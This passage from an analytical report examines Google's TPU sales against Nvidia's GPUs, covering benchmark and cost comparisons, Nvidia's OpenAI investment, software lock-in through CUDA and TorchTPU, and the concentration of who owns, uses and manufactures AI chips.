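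The Qwen3.5 result largely removes one of the September limits. Ironwood could now process prompts separately from answers, and it overtook the GB300 at the same precision. Nvidia responded with a new 4-bit result for the GB300. Shan and colleagues wrote that Ironwood, even with 8-bit numbers, still gave 1.64 times as much per dollar over most of the range. They thought Nvidia could regain a slight lead at 4-bit with more work. On other models, such as GLM-5.2, 4-bit arithmetic can still decide which chip leads.

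These comparisons again use SemiAnalysis's estimates of hourly cost. The benchmark's code is public, so others can run it to check the speeds, but they cannot check the costs this way because the actual prices are in private contracts.

### Tests outside SemiAnalysis

Huang had complained in April that Google would not put TPUs through public tests. He named MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks, and SemiAnalysis's benchmark, which he called InferenceMAX. He said the claimed cost advantage of TPUs made "absolutely zero sense" and that Nvidia offered better performance for its total cost than any other company.

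He had a point at the time. Google helped found MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, but Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that the company did not enter Ironwood in version 6.0 of the inference tests. Google had entered Trillium in version 5.0, with results in April 2025, but entered no TPU in version 5.1.

The complaint is now mostly out of date. SemiAnalysis had tested Ironwood by September, and on 16 November Google (2026) published ten MLPerf Training v6.1 results for Ironwood and for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which Google also rents out. Koparkar (2026) wrote on Nvidia's blog, in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, that Nvidia had the best result in every test and was the only company to enter them all. But Schilling (2026) wrote in the headline of *MLPerf Training v6.1* that Nvidia had scaled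 up to 10,240 GPUs and Google was keeping pace.

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. A larger system can finish sooner and still cost more for the same work, so Nvidia's wins neither support nor contradict SemiAnalysis's claim about cost. No public test yet supports the 52% saving in training, and InferenceX has tested only inference.

### Newer chips on both sides

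Some of Nvidia's wins came from Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. According to Nvidia (2026), a Vera Rubin rack trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the GB300. Koparkar also reported that Vera Rubin did more than ten times as much agent work per watt as the previous generation.

Google says the TPU 8t gives up to 2.7 times as much training performance for the money, and the TPU 8i up to 80% more inference performance for the money, according to Converge Digest. In November 2026 Google announced two more versions, which Vahdat (2026) describes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. They will arrive in 2027, according to Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026). The 8tx encrypts sensitive data on the chip, and the 8i Max combines two TPUs to handle longer texts.

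Google's figures account for price but Nvidia's do not, so comparing them cannot show which company's new chips are cheaper to use. Ibarra and colleagues expect the TPU 8i to compete with Vera Rubin because it can handle 4-bit arithmetic.

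## What it meant for Nvidia and for compute concentration

Concentration of computing power can mean that a few firms design and sell the chips, manufacture them, own them, or decide which AI developers can use them. Google's decision to sell TPUs affects each kind of concentration differently, and it most directly affects Nvidia's position as a seller.

### OpenAI's 30% saving

Patel and colleagues' boldest claim about Nvidia was that OpenAI, which had no TPUs, had already saved about 30% on all its Nvidia equipment because it could threaten to buy from Google. By their account, Nvidia invested in OpenAI instead of cutting prices, which would have lowered its profit margin and alarmed investors. The claim holds only if the investment worked like a discount and Nvidia made it because of the threat from TPUs.

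*Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the two companies signed a letter of intent on 22 September 2025 for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. According to NeoFeed, Nvidia was to pay in ten installments of $10 billion as OpenAI added up to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, or $10 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI spent about $33 billion per gigawatt on Nvidia equipment, the investment would equal about 30% of that spending.

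A buyer gives up nothing in return for a discount, however, and OpenAI had to give Nvidia shares. Suppose OpenAI buys $100 billion of equipment and Nvidia invests $30 billion. If the shares are worth $30 billion, OpenAI has paid full price for its chips. If they are worth $20 billion, Nvidia has overpaid by $10 billion, which amounts to a 10% discount. The discount reaches 30% only if the shares are worthless.

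The price Nvidia eventually paid for its OpenAI stake suggests little or no discount. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced in February that Nvidia would invest $30 billion, alongside $30 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon. It gave a single valuation for the whole round, $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank, which had no GPUs to sell, was willing to invest as much as Nvidia at that valuation. OpenAI still benefited, because it needed cash to buy chips and might have struggled to raise so much elsewhere, but that benefit is much harder to measure than a price cut.

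The evidence about Nvidia's motive is also mixed. The letter of intent came a month before Google and Anthropic announced their deal, but SemiAnalysis had told its clients about the TPU sales in August, so Nvidia may well have known about them. OpenAI was also designing its own chips with Broadcom, as IEEE ComSoc noted, which gave Nvidia a reason to invest in it even without competition from Google. Huang's own explanation, in Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026), was that he believed in OpenAI and considered it one of the most important companies of the time.

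Nvidia was also investing widely. It had pledged to invest $5 billion in the chipmaker Intel days before the OpenAI letter. Its stakes in private companies grew from $3.2 billion in April 2025 to $42.3 billion a year later, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing. The threat from TPUs may have improved OpenAI's terms, but no public evidence shows what Nvidia would have offered without it.

The filing supports one part of SemiAnalysis's reasoning. Nvidia records these stakes as assets and reports gains on them separately from its chip sales. An investment in a customer therefore does not affect Nvidia's gross margin, while a price cut would reduce it.

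The $100 billion plan never took effect. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that it was frozen, and in February the companies replaced it with the $30 billion share purchase, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026). The funding round closed at $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At that valuation, Nvidia's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of the company.

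OpenAI also agreed to use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia-based capacity, 3 for inference and 2 for training. Over those 5 gigawatts, the investment comes to $6 billion per gigawatt. Even if all of it counted as a discount, OpenAI would save only about 18% at the same $33 billion per gigawatt. When SemiAnalysis described the 30% saving as already achieved, most of it depended on money that Nvidia had not committed and did not later invest.

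### Nvidia's sales a year later

Nvidia's business roughly doubled in the year after Google and Anthropic announced their deal, according to Nvidia's results.

| Nvidia, quarter ending in late October | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data center revenue | about $51 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Gross margin | 73.4% | 74.8% |

These figures rule out a large, general price cut. If Nvidia had cut all its prices by 30% while its costs stayed the same, a 75% margin would have fallen to 64%. Nvidia did expect its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Price cuts of about 12% would cause a fall of that size, but so would a 13% rise in costs, which is plausible when a company starts shipping a new generation of chips.

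Nvidia's data center sales to hyperscalers, the largest data center operators, grew more slowly than its sales to other customers, which may be a sign of competition. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its data center revenue, while sales to all other data center customers grew by 195% to $47.5 billion. Together with the totals, these figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71%. Several hyperscalers now design their own AI chips, and their use of those chips could explain part of the difference, although the other customers also started from a much smaller base.

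Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in July 2026 that the company had begun to record a small amount of revenue from TPU orders (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). That revenue understates how many TPUs are outside Google, because Broadcom supplies some of them directly.

In August, the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that Google would sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 for $84 billion, up from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc. Sales of that size would make Google a serious rival to Nvidia, but $84 billion is only about a fifth of what Nvidia's data center business would earn in a year at its October 2026 rate. Google also remains an Nvidia customer, and its cloud was among the first to receive Vera Rubin systems.

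Nvidia's share price is a poor measure of the threat from TPUs. In November 2026 the shares had their longest run of losses since 2008 while the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined the company's accounting, according to Dina's *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (2026). Congress was also scrutinizing Huang's return as chief executive after an interim replacement, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026).

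### What keeps buyers with Nvidia

Developers wrote and tuned most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that buys Nvidia's GPUs can use a lot of free, tested code, and its engineers probably know the tools already. Switching to another chip means rewriting some programs, finding new errors and retuning everything. A cheaper chip is worth this effort to Anthropic, which can spread the work over hundreds of thousands of chips, but perhaps not to a company with a few hundred.

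Google long made it harder than necessary to switch to TPUs. Most developers outside Google build models in PyTorch, an open-source framework from Meta, but Google best supported its own framework, JAX. From 2020 it offered a way to run PyTorch on TPUs, but programmers had to alter their code and wait for it to compile. Some research teams at Meta used this option heavily until 2023, when Meta canceled its TPU contracts because few other teams had adopted it, according to Patel and colleagues.

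TorchTPU, which Google developed with Meta, is Google's attempt to solve the problem. It treats the TPU as an ordinary PyTorch device, so a programmer can in principle move a model by replacing "cuda" with "tpu" in the code. It can also run a program one operation at a time, which makes it easier to find the step that fails. Google released the code on 20 October 2026. Simpson (2026) wrote in *Introducing TorchTPU* that some of Google Cloud's largest customers already used it in production and that the team had tested it on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

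Simpson cautioned that the one-word change would not give a TPU's full speed, because many models have dimensions that suit GPUs. Some models need a different design or custom code for their slowest steps, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Ibarra and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the two main open-source programs for serving models focused their launch-day support for new open models on Nvidia's chips, with passable support for AMD's. They expected TPUs to get launch-day support too once TorchTPU was stable.

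TorchTPU also does little to address SemiAnalysis's complaint about Google's unpublished TPU compiler. It translates PyTorch operations into a standard form and passes them to XLA, Google's compiler system, which produces the instructions for the chip. Programmers can now read the code that prepares a program for the compiler, but that code does not show what the TPU compiler does with the program.

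The release could weaken both Google's and Nvidia's hold on their customers. A company that keeps its models in standard PyTorch can move them to TPUs and back, or to another chip. At the same time, Amazon opened a test version of TorchNeuron, similar software for its Trainium chips.

### Why neoclouds have stayed away

Nvidia sells many GPUs through neoclouds, but Google has had little success with them. The Information reported that Google talked to companies including CoreWeave and Crusoe about hosting TPUs beside their GPUs, but that the talks mostly failed. The week Google announced its plan to deliver TPUs to customers' sites, executives of CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda said they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon.

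Their stated reason was demand. Marc Boroditsky, Nebius's chief revenue officer, said that 99% of the demand his company saw was for Nvidia's GPUs, and that the few customers who asked about TPUs were often former Google employees. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that even if Nvidia's share fell from 99% to 90%, it would be hard not to concentrate on the 90%. He added that Google, Anthropic and Meta, the largest users of TPUs, were also among the largest buyers of GPUs.

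The 99% probably overstates Nvidia's hold on the market, since a customer who wants TPUs has little reason to ask a company that doesn't offer them. The neoclouds depend on Nvidia for more than chips. Nvidia has invested in all three, and in some cases it rents computing power back from neoclouds. In April 2026, it had $30 billion of cloud service commitments across all its suppliers. It had also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of rent for partners' buildings in return for warrants (rights to buy the partners' shares), much like Google's guarantee for Fluidstack.

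Patel and colleagues thought a neocloud that took on TPUs might risk its supply of Nvidia's newest systems. None of the executives said Nvidia had threatened this, and strong demand for GPUs would be enough to explain their choice. Boroditsky expected more variety in the long run, as better software made it easier to use several kinds of chip.

### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI chips was becoming more concentrated before Google began selling its chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak speed at 8-bit precision. This leaves out memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to how much useful work the chips can do.

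Google owned more AI compute than any other company, mainly because of its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put Google's share at about a quarter, or 5 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold. These estimates stop at the end of 2025, before Alphabet's first deliveries to customers' sites, so they can't show whether the sales have changed the trend.

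The reported Anthropic deal gives an idea of the possible effect. An Ironwood has a peak 8-bit speed of 4,614 trillion FLOPs per second, compared with about 1,979 trillion for an H100, so each Ironwood counts as 2.33 H100-equivalents.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold, as SemiAnalysis reported | 400,000 | about 0.9 million | Anthropic or a leasing company |
| Rented through Google Cloud | 600,000 | about 1.4 million | Google |

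The sold chips equal almost 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025. But that total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million. Selling the 400,000 chips instead of keeping them would then lower Google's share by only about one and a half percentage points.

The combined share of the five hyperscalers would fall by the same amount, but only because the new owner is not one of them. If Google sold the chips to Meta or Oracle, Google's share would fall but the combined share would stay at 71%. The Anthropic chips may not belong to an AI developer either, since finance companies own the TPUs that Anthropic leases outside Google's cloud. Ownership then spreads to investors who have no use for the chips, while Anthropic decides what to run on them.

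### Which developers can get them

Most leading AI developers rent their computing power, so ownership figures are a poor guide to who can use it. Epoch AI's rough estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, at least 1 million for Anthropic and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. It thought Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's total, because about half went to Google Cloud and some of the rest to other work, such as recommending content. These four developers and Meta, the five with the most computing power, probably used less than half of the world's supply.

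TPUs have clearly given at least one AI developer, Anthropic, more choice. A million Ironwoods amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, about twice Epoch AI's minimum estimate for all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Anthropic can also compare Google's offers with those of Nvidia and Amazon. This matters most when chips are scarce, because a developer with only one possible supplier must accept that supplier's price and wait time. Chips were scarce in 2026, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of the year.

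A second supplier could help the largest developers more than their smaller competitors, because Google delivers TPUs to only a few chosen customers. Others can rent TPUs, and TorchTPU should make that easier, but they are unlikely to get the price or the engineering help that Anthropic does.

Epoch AI illustrated how quickly that could concentrate the use of chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. This is not a forecast, and chip production may well be too slow for it. In this scenario, two developers would use most of the chips even though more companies sold and owned them.

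Google is both Anthropic's rival and one of its investors, which is another reason for caution. According to Patel and colleagues, Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Google agreed to own no more than 15% of the company. These limits keep Google from controlling Anthropic through its shares, but they do not reduce Anthropic's need for Google's chips.

On Alphabet's July 2026 earnings call, Pichai repeated that Google's own models come first, Ghoshal reported. Pichai said TPU sales would grow with demand, but only as far as supply and those models' needs allowed. Nvidia also decides who gets scarce chips, and it can favor companies it has invested in. Google has the added problem that a chip it supplies to Anthropic could have helped train Gemini, its own competing model.

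So far Google has supplied Anthropic, its rival, generously. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029, which would be odd if Google wanted to limit Anthropic's access to computing power. Anthropic's long contracts and use of other chips give it some protection. The risk is greater for a developer that relies on TPUs alone and needs more of them during a shortage.

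### Who makes them

Google and Nvidia design competing chips but depend on many of the same manufacturers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for both and, according to IEEE ComSoc, also makes Meta's and Microsoft's own AI chips. Ironwood and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use the same type of fast memory, HBM3E, which comes from only three large makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

A customer that moves from GPUs to TPUs therefore depends less on Nvidia but just as much on TSMC. An earthquake or a blockade that stopped production in Taiwan would cut the supply of both chips. Google and Nvidia also compete for the same factory capacity and memory, so an extra TPU may mean one fewer GPU. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer, and any capacity they cover is unavailable to Google and Broadcom.
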